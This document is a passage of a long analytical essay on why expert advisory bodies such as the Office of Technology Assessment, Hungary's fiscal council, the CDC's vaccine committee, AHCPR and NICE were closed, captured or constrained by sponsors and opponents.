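The official reason for closing the office was that it duplicated work done elsewhere, but the evidence for this is poor. The Senate committee denied that the research service did the same work. The General Accounting Office did not publish a technology assessment until November 2002, and an outside review found that one only minimally useful to Congress. Congress did turn to the National Academies, requesting 59 reports in 1997–98 compared with the usual 22 or so in each two-year Congress, but the number was back to normal by 2001–02. Since members did not keep looking for a replacement, they could apparently do without the office's work, though that does not mean anyone else was doing it.

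Slowness does not explain the office's closure, because the House committee named the National Academy of Sciences as one of the substitutes. Peter Blair, an Academy official, testified in 2006 that the Academy's studies took 18 months on average, and that negotiating the contract often added six to nine months before a study could start. Slowness may have hurt the office indirectly. Members seldom had to wait for one of its reports before they could vote, so few learned to depend on it.

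The remaining explanation is that the cut was small and hardly anyone would fight it. The office cost about one percent of what Congress spent on itself, and closing it let the new majority say it had abolished a whole agency. Carpenter and Lewis argued that closures usually cost money at first, but the $3.6 million for closing this office equaled only about two months of its normal budget.

The rules that had kept the office neutral also left it with few defenders. Only committee leaders could request studies, and in 21 years only 31 members of Congress had sat on its board. Every House committee chair in 1995 was new, and a large class of first-term members had barely heard of the office. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. The majority did not get much credit for the cut. Bimber found that the press tended to treat it either as short-sighted or as the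 end of another congressional perk, like free ice deliveries.

This last explanation fits the record best, though the first explains part of it. Bias alone would have ended the office only if many members of the new majority had strongly disliked it. Because the office was a small, unfamiliar item in a large bill, it could disappear if most of them had no reason to save it.

### The Congressional Budget Office

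Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, two years after the Office of Technology Assessment and for much the same reason. Members no longer wanted to rely on the president's figures. Its staff are nonpartisan too, and they make no policy recommendations. It has also angered powerful people, as in February 1994, when it found that Clinton's health plan would add to the deficit in its first years, although the White House had promised savings.

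Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, the Congressional Budget Office does work that Congress has to use. The law that created it requires it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee sends to the full House or Senate. A member can raise a formal objection, called a point of order, against a bill that breaks the agreed budget limits, and the figures used to settle the matter usually come from the budget office. In March 1995, while Republicans were preparing to close the Office of Technology Assessment, they gave the budget office the new duty of estimating what bills would cost state governments and private companies. That autumn they insisted that Clinton use its forecasts in the balanced-budget negotiations.

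*The Political Economy of Expertise*, an essay in Cato Unbound (2019), quotes Bimber's judgment that the Office of Technology Assessment had a less formal place in policymaking than its sister agencies. It also suggests that the office might have survived if it had been less neutral and had one party as its protector. That seems doubtful, because the obvious protector was the Democratic Party, which had just lost both chambers of Congress. The Congressional Budget Office is also neutral and has survived for more than fifty years, so neutrality seems dangerous mainly for a body whose findings nobody is obliged to use.

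Two offices are weak evidence for a general pattern, and these two differ in other ways. Every committee deals with money, and a cost estimate is a single number that the budget office can often produce in days or weeks. It would be hard to require a two-year study of a bill's technology before the bill could pass.

### A law without an office

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law, although nobody has appointed its board, director or advisory council. In principle, Congress could restart it just by funding it, as it did in 2009 for the Administrative Conference, which it had also defunded in 1995. Attempts to restore the Office of Technology Assessment's funding began in 2001.

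| Year | Attempt | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill by Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, with 87 cosponsors | $20 million a year | No action in committee |
| 2003 | Holt's second bill, with 65 cosponsors | $20 million a year | No action in committee |
| 2007 | Part of a Senate energy bill by Chuck Hagel, a Republican | $25 million a year | No action in committee |
| 2011, 2014, 2016, 2017 | Amendments to House spending bills | $2.5 million each | House rejected all four, by 179 to 223 in 2016 |
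| 2019 | Item in the House spending bill for Congress | $6 million | Passed the House, missing from the final act |
| 2019 | Bill by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, with 51 cosponsors | Not stated | No action in committee |
| 2025 | Letter from 34 House Democrats | $6 million | A request to the committee that funds Congress |
| 2026 | New Takano bill, H.R. 10946 | Not stated | Introduced in late October |

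Later proposals were for smaller sums. Takano's bill had 51 cosponsors in 2019, then 31 and 11 when he reintroduced it. The bills also changed to address the old complaints. The 2019 version would have let any member of Congress request a study and let staff give quick advice without going through the board.

The 2026 bill would rename the body the Congressional Office of Technology and have it answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). One of the bill's leaders is a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, but Takano introduced it with only about two months left for Congress to pass it. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2026) that neither existing agency can do the same job, because GAO mainly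 evaluates programs already under way and the Congressional Research Service has to give fast answers on every subject.

### The case against bringing it back

The better argument against reviving the office is that Congress lacks the staff to use the advice it already gets, and another long study does little for a member who has nobody to read it. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center described Congress as one of the most advised bodies in the world, and attributed the problem to the gap between the information it receives and what it can absorb. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question for Congress that year, counted 38 percent fewer committee staff in 2015 than in 1981.

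The academy recommended strengthening the two existing agencies and adding a small office under a science adviser to Congress, mainly to help committees find and hire experts. It did not evaluate reviving the old office. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, explained that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to fund that office, so a new one might lack the support to survive. The essay in Cato Unbound adds that the founders in 1972 wanted power against the White House as well as knowledge, that members of both parties now care less about this power, and that Congress would probably close a revived office again.

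This argument is strong on the politics but weaker on whether Congress needs the office, because a body can do valuable work and still struggle to survive. Some of the pressure for revival has come from the right. In 2018 the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called for Congress to reopen the office as the easiest way to improve lawmakers' knowledge of technology. But the point about staff is good, and a revived office would have to address it with short answers and personal briefings, as the recent bills try to do.

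### The team at the Government Accountability Office

Opponents also say that Congress already has a replacement. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO chose to study the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year. In 2019, after Congress asked for a more prominent unit, GAO set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team began with 49 people and planned to grow to 70 within the year and eventually to 100 to 140, depending on how much work Congress requested. These numbers can't be compared directly with the old office's staff of 143, because the team also audits federal science programs and advises on engineering costs.

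In a September 2025 statement to Duffany, GAO reported close to 40 assessments since 2019, along with short explainers on subjects such as AI agents. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said the team could meet "almost any congressional S&T need". Critics reply that GAO has an auditor's culture, focused on how programs have performed in the past. They add that the team has no bipartisan board of its own and competes for money inside a much larger agency.

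That competition became serious in 2025, when a House bill proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 percent. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that he would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and curtail the agency's own work on science and technology. The team was still working in 2026. GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 has several goals on emerging technology, as Will (2026) reported in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*.

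No statute protects the team. It grew out of instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills, and the head of GAO could reorganize it. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill drafted by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would write the team into law. The commission, which Congress set up to study the security side of biotechnology, also drafted a separate bill for a science adviser to Congress, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), along the lines the academy had recommended.

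The first draft of the bill would let any member of Congress ask the team for help, give its staff "complete research independence", and require GAO to list the team's budget as a separate item. The team would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was still looking for members of Congress to introduce the bill.

The draft would authorize $13.4 million a year, well under half of the Office of Technology Assessment's final budget of $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. According to the commission's summary, the bill would appropriate this money, but the text only authorizes it, so Congress would still decide each year how much to provide, if anything. The old office depended on the same annual vote, and its statute did not help when Congress cut its funding to zero.

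## Advice the sponsor did not want: presidential panels, fiscal councils and vaccine advisers

Many advisory bodies work for one president, minister or cabinet that can end them at will, whereas no single member of Congress could have closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Such a body has to stay useful to its sponsor or find protection elsewhere, such as a legislature that would object, a law that makes removal hard, or outsiders who rely on the findings and can go to court.

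An advisory body can be useful without agreeing with its sponsor. A president may welcome bad news in private, before he has committed himself, but he will like it much less when his opponents quote it in a Senate hearing.

### Nixon and his scientists

President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members were part-time advisers, mostly university scientists, and they gave him a second opinion on what the Pentagon told him about weapons. No statute established the committee, so any president could abolish it.

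Missile defense strained the arrangement first. In January 1967, President Johnson called in his science adviser and all the previous ones, and they told him that a defense against a large Soviet attack would not work. He announced a smaller system that autumn anyway. When President Nixon revised the plan in 1969, Congress held hearings, and several former committee members, including Herbert York and Eisenhower's science adviser George Kistiakowsky, publicly argued against the new version. The system survived a tied Senate vote that August.

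The second dispute was over the supersonic transport, an airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. In 1969 the White House asked a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin to review it. The panel advised the government to stop paying. Nixon continued the project and kept the report private. In 1970 Garwin, by then a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, testified against the aircraft in Congress. He spoke for himself and did not disclose the report. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The report came out that August, after citizens sued for it.

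The White House saw this as disloyalty because a member of the president's own committee had helped defeat the president's program. Garwin's defenders replied that he had used public information and that Congress was entitled to hear from an expert. Both descriptions are accurate, and no written rule settled whether his duty to the president or his duty to inform Congress came first.

After his re-election in November 1972, Nixon accepted the members' resignations and named no successors. In January 1973 he sent Congress a plan to abolish the Office of Science and Technology, the committee's White House staff, and the plan took effect that July. The director of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, became science adviser while keeping that job. He had an agency budget to protect and no committee of outsiders to support him.

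Historians usually blame public testimony for the end of the President's Science Advisory Committee. It was probably the main cause, but Nixon kept the committee for more than two years after Richard Garwin testified against the supersonic transport, and the 1973 reorganization plan also closed the White House offices for space policy and emergency planning. Nixon was cutting his staff generally, and nobody close to him had a reason to defend the committee.

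In 1976 Congress established a White House science office by law, and it still exists, but the panel of outside scientists did not get the same legal protection. President George H. W. Bush revived the panel by executive order in 1990, and later presidents have set up their own versions and chosen the members.

### Hungary's budget forecaster

A fiscal council is an official body that checks a government's budget forecasts. Hungary's parliament created one in late 2008, shortly after the country had needed an international rescue loan. Years of optimistic budgets had contributed to the trouble, and the council was supposed to make them harder to write. The head of state, the central bank governor and the head of the state audit office each nominated one of its three members, and parliament elected them for nine years. The chairman, György Kopits, was a former International Monetary Fund economist.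 The council's analysts made their own forecasts and estimated what bills would cost. The council could publish these numbers but could not block a budget.

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament. The new government's first budget combined a flat income tax with special levies on banks and other industries, and redirected contributions from private pension funds to the state. The council criticized the plans. Within weeks, the majority cut nearly all of the council's funding, and its staff lost their jobs at the turn of the year.

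Parliament kept the Fiscal Council's name, but from 2011 its members were the central bank governor, the head of the audit office and a chairman appointed by the head of state. The first new chairman, Zsigmond Járai, had been finance minister in Orbán's earlier government. The constitution that took effect in January 2012 gave the new council far more power than the old one by requiring its consent before parliament can pass a budget. If no budget passes by the end of March, the head of state may dissolve parliament.

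So the council lost its analysts and gained a veto. Long terms and a founding law would have protected it from a minister acting alone, but they did little against a majority that could rewrite the law and, soon afterwards, the constitution.

### Seventeen vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, since 1964. Its working groups review the evidence on who should receive a vaccine and when. The full committee votes in public, and the CDC's director decides whether to adopt its recommendation.

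Several laws attach consequences to those votes. Brian Murphy, the federal judge who later heard the case, set them out in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends, at no cost to the patient. Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and some veterans' benefits must also cover them. Another federal program buys vaccines for children from a list the committee draws up.

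Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In May he told the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children, without consulting the agency's vaccine advisory committee. On June 9 he dismissed all seventeen members of the committee, and two days later he announced the first replacements. Murphy found that selecting members usually took about two years and included an open call for candidates and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's selection took less than four months, even on the most generous reading. He also excluded medical societies from the committee's working groups, calling them special interest groups.

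The new members soon changed the advice:

- In June 2025 they voted against flu shots containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
- In September they moved COVID vaccination from a routine recommendation to an individual decision between patient and clinician.
- In December they voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative, including the dose given at birth.

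The CDC adopted all of these. Then, on January 5, 2026, its acting head cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from seventeen to eleven. He did so without the committee, though Kennedy had by then chosen every member.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On March 16, 2026, Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of thirteen members and every vote they had taken. He relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be "fairly balanced" in viewpoint and the functions they perform. Only six of the fifteen people then on the committee appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician, whom Murphy accepted as experts in their own fields. He acknowledged that better evidence of their qualifications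 might exist, but the government had offered little beyond the biographies on the committee's website.

The judge struggled to choose a remedy and rejected what each side proposed. The medical groups wanted him to forbid further meetings, but that would have assumed the department could not assemble a lawful committee. The government wanted him to remove only as many members as balance required, but then he would have been choosing who stayed. He suspended all thirteen challenged appointments and did not reinstate the original seventeen members.

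The government appealed only the part about the members. *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) describes the committee as "primarily advisory" because its recommendations affect insurance only after the CDC's director adopts them. At the hearing on October 6, the government's lawyers said that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee while any new appointment might also be blocked. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the three judges were uneasy with Murphy's order. The chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees, or what harm the block was meant to address.

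Since the ruling the committee has been unable to do its work. By the time of the hearing it had cancelled two meetings, and a third was in doubt. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) gives one example of the stalled work, a new flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults and had won approval from the drug regulator. According to *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), the former CDC director Rochelle Walensky listed other gaps at a medical conference this autumn, including whether to give infants an extra early dose during the current measles outbreak. At the same session, Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the advice that medical societies now issue themselves "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one".

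Meanwhile, the department gave the committee a new charter in June 2026 that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines and gave more weight to other ways of preventing disease. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports critics' fears about the change. After an executive order on August 10, the department also asked for public comments on the categories of recommendation themselves. HHS's *Request for Information* (2026) raises a presumption in favor of individual autonomy and religious freedom as one thing to weigh. If the categories change, even a future committee full of vaccine specialists could have fewer ways to recommend a vaccine for everyone.

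### Two forecasting offices

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compared the long-term military strength of the United States with that of its rivals, mostly in secret studies for the defense secretary. Andrew Marshall ran it from 1973 until he retired in 2015 at 93. The office depended on the defense secretary, but when Secretary William Cohen tried to move it out of the Pentagon in 1997, Marshall's allies in Congress and the press protested, and Cohen gave up.

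On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed, its staff reassigned, and a plan drawn up to rebuild it in line with his priorities. Marshall had died in 2019, and the office had lost some of its support. Senator Charles Grassley, who had defended the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, had complained for years that Marshall's old office spent money on doubtful outside studies and neglected its main task. Hegseth's order did not object to any particular finding, so he may just have wanted his own strategists. The closure is weaker evidence that sponsors punish bad news than the fate of Nixon's scientists or Hungary's council.

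The second office, the Strategic Futures Group, was part of the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the US intelligence agencies. The group wrote *Global Trends*, a public forecast of the next two decades or so, which the council had published about every four years since the 1990s. On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced the group's closure as part of a plan to cut her office's staff by more than 40 percent. Her office said the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda opposed to the president's priorities.

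The administration had already quarreled with the parent council that spring, when the council's analysts concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had claimed the opposite to justify deporting alleged members under a 1798 law. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy, who had once run the futures group. Her office accused them of politicizing intelligence, but their defenders said she was punishing them for the finding.

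Outsiders could not judge the complaint about *Global Trends* because the group had not yet published the draft. A twenty-year forecast also can't be confirmed in time to help the people who wrote it. An office that makes such forecasts has no recent record of success to show, so it depends more than most on its sponsor's goodwill.

### Abolishing a body and replacing its members

Nixon gained little by ending his committee except its silence. Its findings had bound nobody, so it had no authority for him to take over. Control of the vaccine committee was worth much more. If Kennedy had abolished it, the laws on insurance and children's vaccines would have referred to a body that no longer existed, and its old recommendations might have stayed in force. By replacing the members, he kept the committee's name, its place in those laws and its power to issue new recommendations.

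Kennedy knew that the recommendations mattered. In August 2025, when the pediatricians published their own vaccine schedule, he warned that doctors and hospitals who departed from the CDC's list would lose their legal protection against injury claims. In court, his lawyers argued that the CDC's schedules were only recommendations and did not bind the states. They also told Murphy that a judge could not review even a policy of encouraging people to catch measles. Murphy quoted Kennedy's warning against the lawyers.

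The same legal force allowed the doctors to fight back in court. Murphy said he suspended the votes themselves because they decide what insurers must pay for. The doctors could sue because they had a direct interest in the committee's work. The scientists Nixon dismissed had no comparable claim, since no law gave them a seat and their advice on an airliner did not affect anyone's insurance coverage. A hostile sponsor therefore has more to gain from controlling a body whose findings carry legal weight, but others can defend such a body in court more easily.

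A parent who looks up the vaccine schedule still sees the same agency and committee, and Hungary's fiscal council looks stronger on paper than it did under Kopits.

### Are leaders entitled to choose their advisers?

Elected leaders answer to voters for their decisions, so they have a good claim to choose their advisers. Experts can be biased, and a panel that picks its own successors can stay biased for decades. Kennedy's department pointed out that the Biden administration had appointed all seventeen vaccine advisers, thirteen of them in 2024. Without the dismissals, it said, the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. A newly elected government can reasonably find that frustrating.

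The claim is strongest for a panel like Nixon's, which existed to advise one man. If he no longer trusted its members, making him keep them would have achieved nothing, because he could have stopped reading their reports. Congress had just created the Office of Technology Assessment to provide its own advice. The public lost mainly the chance to hear Garwin testify, which he could do without a seat on the committee. Much the same applies to Hegseth and the secret studies written for the defense secretary.

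Hungary's treatment of its fiscal council is much harder to defend on these grounds, although Orbán's majority was large and acted within its legal powers. The council was meant to tell voters and parliament whether the government's figures were believable, so a government that picks the council's members chooses who checks its figures. The majority could not claim that unelected experts were obstructing it, because the original council could only publish its assessments. The council was given a veto only later, when its members were more acceptable to the majority.

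The vaccine committee falls between the two. It advises the secretary's own agency, and Murphy accepted that officials have wide discretion over whom to appoint. But pediatricians, insurers and state governments also have to act on its findings, and they did not choose Kennedy as their adviser. The 1972 act handles this fairly sensibly by letting an official change the members but requiring the new panel to be balanced and competent for its task. Kennedy could probably have replaced members lawfully as their terms ended, by taking open nominations and choosing candidates who knew the field. The department skipped roughly that process earlier, but it is now accepting nominations until December 31, 2026.

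Kennedy said that conflicts of interest plagued the committee, a charge that outsiders could check. In August 2025 Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to about 5 percent in 2024. The problem had been real, but the committee had largely dealt with it before he arrived. Experts may also be biased by shared assumptions that disclosure forms don't record. Adding critics to the panel would have tested those assumptions, but Kennedy dismissed every member, so none remained to argue with the critics.

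## Opposition from the people being judged: health technology and treatment guidelines

A body can also lose its funding over findings that did not bother its sponsor. When experts conclude that a treatment does not work, the doctors who provide it and the companies that supply it lose income, and they can complain to the legislators who fund the experts.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such complaints tend to come from one side. Suppose a panel finds an operation useless, and a public insurer that was spending $300 million a year on it stops paying. If 3,000 surgeons share that money, each loses an average of $100,000 a year. If 150 million taxpayers fund the insurer, each saves $2. A surgeon has a strong reason to write to Congress, and probably belongs to a society that will draft the letter. A taxpayer saves the $2 whether or not he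 writes. The patients with the most to gain are those who would otherwise have had the useless operation, and they don't know who they are.

The argument is weaker when one organization collects the savings. An insurer that keeps the whole $300 million has as much at stake as all the surgeons together.

### The National Center for Health Care Technology

Congress created this center in 1978, partly because of studies by the Office of Technology Assessment. Its job was to fund research on which treatments worked, publish what researchers already knew, and advise Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, on what to pay for. Medicare may pay only for "reasonable and necessary" care, and its officials had settled doubtful cases by asking whichever government doctors and scientists they could reach.

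*Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology* (Blumenthal 1983) reports that the center answered more than 70 requests from Medicare and advised against payment in about 40 percent of its opinions. Medicare followed the advice in virtually every case. Outside analysts estimated that some of these decisions saved between $100 million and several billion dollars. Congress had authorized $73 million for the center over three years but provided only $7.8 million, so even the lowest estimate of the savings was more than twelve times its funding.

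Two associations opposed the center. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, denied that anyone outside the profession could judge whether a treatment worked. It objected in particular to the expert council's power to publish model standards of practice, a power the council had never used. The Health Industry Manufacturers Association, which represented 450 makers of medical devices, feared that a mistaken evaluation could ruin a small company with one product. It wanted the center to stop listing technologies that were about to enter general use.

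Senator Orrin Hatch, whose staff worked closely with both groups, had the power over standards removed from the law in 1981. Congress renewed the center that year and authorized up to $12 million over three years, but then gave it no money. It closed in October.

Lobbying was only part of the reason the center closed. President Carter's budget office had already cut its budget requests repeatedly. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, had opposed the center as a congressman and called its supporters "latter-day Luddites". Colleagues said he had decided to close it before he took the job. Officials at the National Institutes of Health, which ran its own consensus conferences on treatments, told congressional staff that the center was unnecessary. The insurers Blue Cross and Mutual of Omaha, which might have used its findings, made only brief efforts to save it.

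The center's advice on payment had more support than the rest of its work, though by Olson's argument it should have had the least, since it cost doctors and manufacturers the most. Hatch's staff became less opposed when they saw the savings. The manufacturers' officials conceded privately that Medicare would make such decisions anyway, and they preferred well-informed ones. After the center closed, the health department quickly revived the advisory work in a smaller and less visible unit of the National Center for Health Services Research. Medicare's managers benefited directly from this advice and could share the blame for refusals. Nobody in government needed the research program in the same way, and Blumenthal thought its prospects were the worst.

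### The back-pain guideline

In 1989 Congress replaced the National Center for Health Services Research with the larger Agency for Health Care Policy and Research. Its supporters wanted it to fund research and also write guidelines for doctors, because studies had shown that doctors in different places treated similar patients very differently. Its budget grew from $53 million at the start to $162 million in fiscal year 1995. Between 1992 and 1996 it issued 19 guidelines, each written by a different panel of outside experts.

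A research team funded by the agency had reviewed studies of spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, often with metal screws. The team found no evidence to support the operation and reported frequent complications. In 1994 a committee of the North American Spine Society, the main association of back surgeons, attacked the review in the journal *Spine*. The committee criticized the review's methods, warned that insurers might use it to limit fusions, and accused the agency of wasting public money.

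The guideline on acute low back pain followed on December 8, 1994. Its panel had 23 members, four of them surgeons. In *AHCPR -- It Did Not Happen By Accident*, Sportelli (1995) told fellow chiropractors that the panel had concluded that many cases clear up within a few days without treatment. According to The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*, the panel found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and advised patients and doctors to try other methods first. A manufacturer of spinal screws had tried and failed to block publication in court.

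The campaign then moved to Congress. According to an account by Bradford Gray and colleagues, quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, a Virginia back surgeon named Neil Kahanovitz founded a lobbying group called the Center for Patient Advocacy, which organized letters against the agency. One of his patients worked for Representative Henry Bonilla, who became a leader of the effort to end the agency's funding, along with Sam Johnson and Gerald Solomon.

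There are conflicting accounts of the House vote. In most, the House passed a 1996 spending bill with nothing for the agency, and the Senate restored money after professional societies lobbied hard. But Ginieczki (2010), in *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep’s Clothing?*, writes that Johnson's floor amendment to remove the money failed. This account deserves some weight because Ginieczki later handled the agency's relations with Congress. The agency survived with about a quarter less money, and in 1996 it stopped writing guidelines.

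Political timing helped the surgeons. The agency had worked on cost estimates for President Clinton's failed health plan, and many in the new Republican majority saw it as partisan. Eye surgeons had attacked its cataract research in 1993, under a Democratic Congress, but never tried to cut its budget. They stopped objecting when the data helped them discredit a report by government auditors that alleged widespread unnecessary surgery.

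The same Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, although that office had no opponent as determined as the spine surgeons. The agency the surgeons opposed probably survived because it paid for research at universities and hospitals, so closing it would also have hurt an organized group. The Office of Technology Assessment had no comparable group of grant recipients.

### Were the surgeons right?

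They had a point about the evidence on fusion. The review, which Judith Turner and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 1992, covered 47 studies, none of them a randomized trial. The share of patients with satisfactory results ranged from 16 to 95 percent across the studies. Such evidence could not show whether fusion worked or failed.

Trials came later, mostly from Europe. In Sweden, Peter Fritzell and colleagues (2001) found that fusion did better than ordinary physiotherapy among 294 patients with chronic back pain. In Britain, Jeremy Fairbank and colleagues (2005) compared fusion with an intensive program of exercise and counseling in 349 patients, and found no clear evidence that surgery was better. Fusion therefore seems to help some people, but perhaps no more than a good exercise program would. The surgeons were right that the review had not settled the question, but ending the agency's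 funding, as they had demanded, would have made it harder to pay for trials that could settle it.

None of these trials tested the 1994 guideline, which covered pain of less than three months. Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery* quotes a neurosurgeons' spokesman as saying that the panel had "overstepped" on surgery. Richard Deyo, a panel member, defended the guideline as a "reasonable model" in Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete Says Richard Deyo MD*, but admitted that it was already out of date. Its main advice, to avoid early surgery unless there are signs of something serious, is now ordinary practice.

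### What the agency gave up

After 1996 the agency paid university centers and other groups to summarize the evidence, and left medical societies and insurers to turn the summaries into advice. It still influenced treatment but no longer told doctors what to do, and specialists gained more control over the guidelines for their own procedures. This was a serious loss, since writing guidelines had been one of the main reasons for creating the agency.

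The agency's name also changed. Congressional staff had put "policy" in the title in 1989 to signal that the agency was more than another research office. Ten years later the word looked like a liability, and Managed Care (1999) reported that both versions of the renewal bill dropped it. According to *AHCPR And The Changing Politics Of Health Services Research* (2003), the new Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) won overwhelming support.

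The agency then grew by working on problems that no profession wanted to defend. After a famous 1999 report on medical errors, senators gave it $50 million to study how to prevent them, and later budgets added money for hospital infections. The 2009 economic stimulus provided $300 million to compare treatments. Ginieczki found that the appropriations subcommittees became more protective of the agency as its budget rose, but also began setting many of its priorities themselves.

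Giving up the guidelines made sense if the alternative was closure, but it protected the agency only temporarily. In June 2015 the House Appropriations Committee backed a bill to abolish the agency. The final budget instead cut its funding from $364 million to $334 million, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Should AHRQ’s Survival in 2016 Be Seen as an Existential Triumph?*

In 2025 the threat to AHRQ came from the health department's reorganization, not from surgeons. The department dismissed the staff who managed the agency's grants. Congress still provided about $345 million for fiscal year 2026. It also required the department to staff the agency properly, according to FABBS, a federation of behavioral-science societies (*What is Happening at AHRQ?*, 2026). In July, Allen (*Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency*, 2026) found that the agency had spent less than $15 million of this money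 on grants and had issued no new ones for over a year. About 75 percent of its staff had left.

That month the agency halted at least 104 grants, saying it wanted to focus on priorities such as patient safety and antibiotic resistance. Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026) reported that one of them had funded a trial of careful antibiotic use in 40 hospitals. The department replied that it had not terminated the grants but had only declined to continue them, as the law allows.

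GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a legal decision of October 7, 2026, held that the department had unlawfully withheld AHRQ's 2025 money. On the same day AHRQ (2026) announced a prize competition for using AI in health care. The agency still has a statute and a budget and still makes announcements, but AcademyHealth (2026), in *Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking*, could not establish how much of its money was reaching researchers. Uncontroversial work helped the agency keep its supporters in Congress, but Congress had no quick way to make the department spend the money.

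### A body that kept writing guidelines

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has issued unwelcome findings since 1999. One of its first was that the National Health Service (NHS) should not pay for the flu drug Relenza, and the manufacturer threatened to leave Britain. For most of its history NICE has usually refused drugs that cost more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life.

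NICE has also been through two disputes over treatments for back pain, neither of which threatened its existence. After a NICE panel advised against spinal injections in 2009, members of the British Pain Society forced out their own president, Paul Watson, who had helped write the guideline. In 2016 NICE told the NHS not to offer spinal fusion for low back pain except in a randomized trial, which is close to what the American surgeons had feared.

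One difference is that since 2002 the NHS in England and Wales has had a legal duty to pay for any treatment that NICE recommends in a technology appraisal, normally within three months. Most appraisals approve the product for at least some patients, so manufacturers gain guaranteed sales from the system and would lose them if it closed. American manufacturers had much less to gain from the National Center because Medicare generally paid for new treatments unless somebody objected. An assessment could usually only reduce their revenue.

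Companies, patient groups and professional bodies can also appeal against an appraisal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that was unreasonable given the evidence. They can then go to court, as the drug company Eisai did over treatments for Alzheimer's disease. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had to give the company a working copy of its cost model, a decision about procedure rather than the science. The spine surgeons could criticize the 1994 guideline in journals, but they had no appeal panel, and Congress was the only place where they could act against it.

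NICE also issues dozens of appraisals a year, using a published method. A company that loses one case will soon have another, so it has a reason to stay on working terms with NICE. The American agency's payment advice and research attracted little attention, so Congress could judge it by a single guideline.

These advantages don't fully explain NICE's survival. Its clinical guidelines, including those on back pain, are not binding, so the duty to pay protects them only because NICE also produces the appraisals. In Britain, a government with a majority controls the budget, so a few angry members of Parliament can't remove an agency's funding the way American representatives can try to. Ministers also like having someone else refuse expensive drugs, much as Medicare's managers did.

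The opponents have still won concessions. From 2011 the government ran a separate fund for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, and spent more than £1 billion on it in five years. In December 2025, as part of an agreement with the United States on medicines, the government said it would raise NICE's usual limit to between £25,000 and £35,000. Drug companies had wanted a higher limit for years, and they got it without NICE being abolished.

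## Markets that the public or the law would not accept: election betting, the Policy Analysis Market and Intrade

Most opponents of prediction markets have objected to the betting itself. They lost nothing from the forecasts, whereas the surgeons who fought the back-pain guideline stood to lose income. Rhode and Strumpf (2008), in *Historical Political Futures Markets*, quote a Venetian ambassador who reported in 1549 that cardinals' attendants were sharing wagers with Roman merchants, who therefore knew how the voting for a new pope was going. In 1591 Pope Gregory XIV banned bets on papal elections and on how long a pope would reign, on pain of excommunication, but the ban only pushed the betting underground.

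### Election betting in New York, 1868 to 1940

Early American election betting was largely a way to boast about a candidate. His friends offered public bets on him to show confidence, and party newspapers printed the challenges. Critics called the practice a form of vote buying, since a man with money on the result had a reason to pay for votes. By the late 1840s many states had made election betting illegal.

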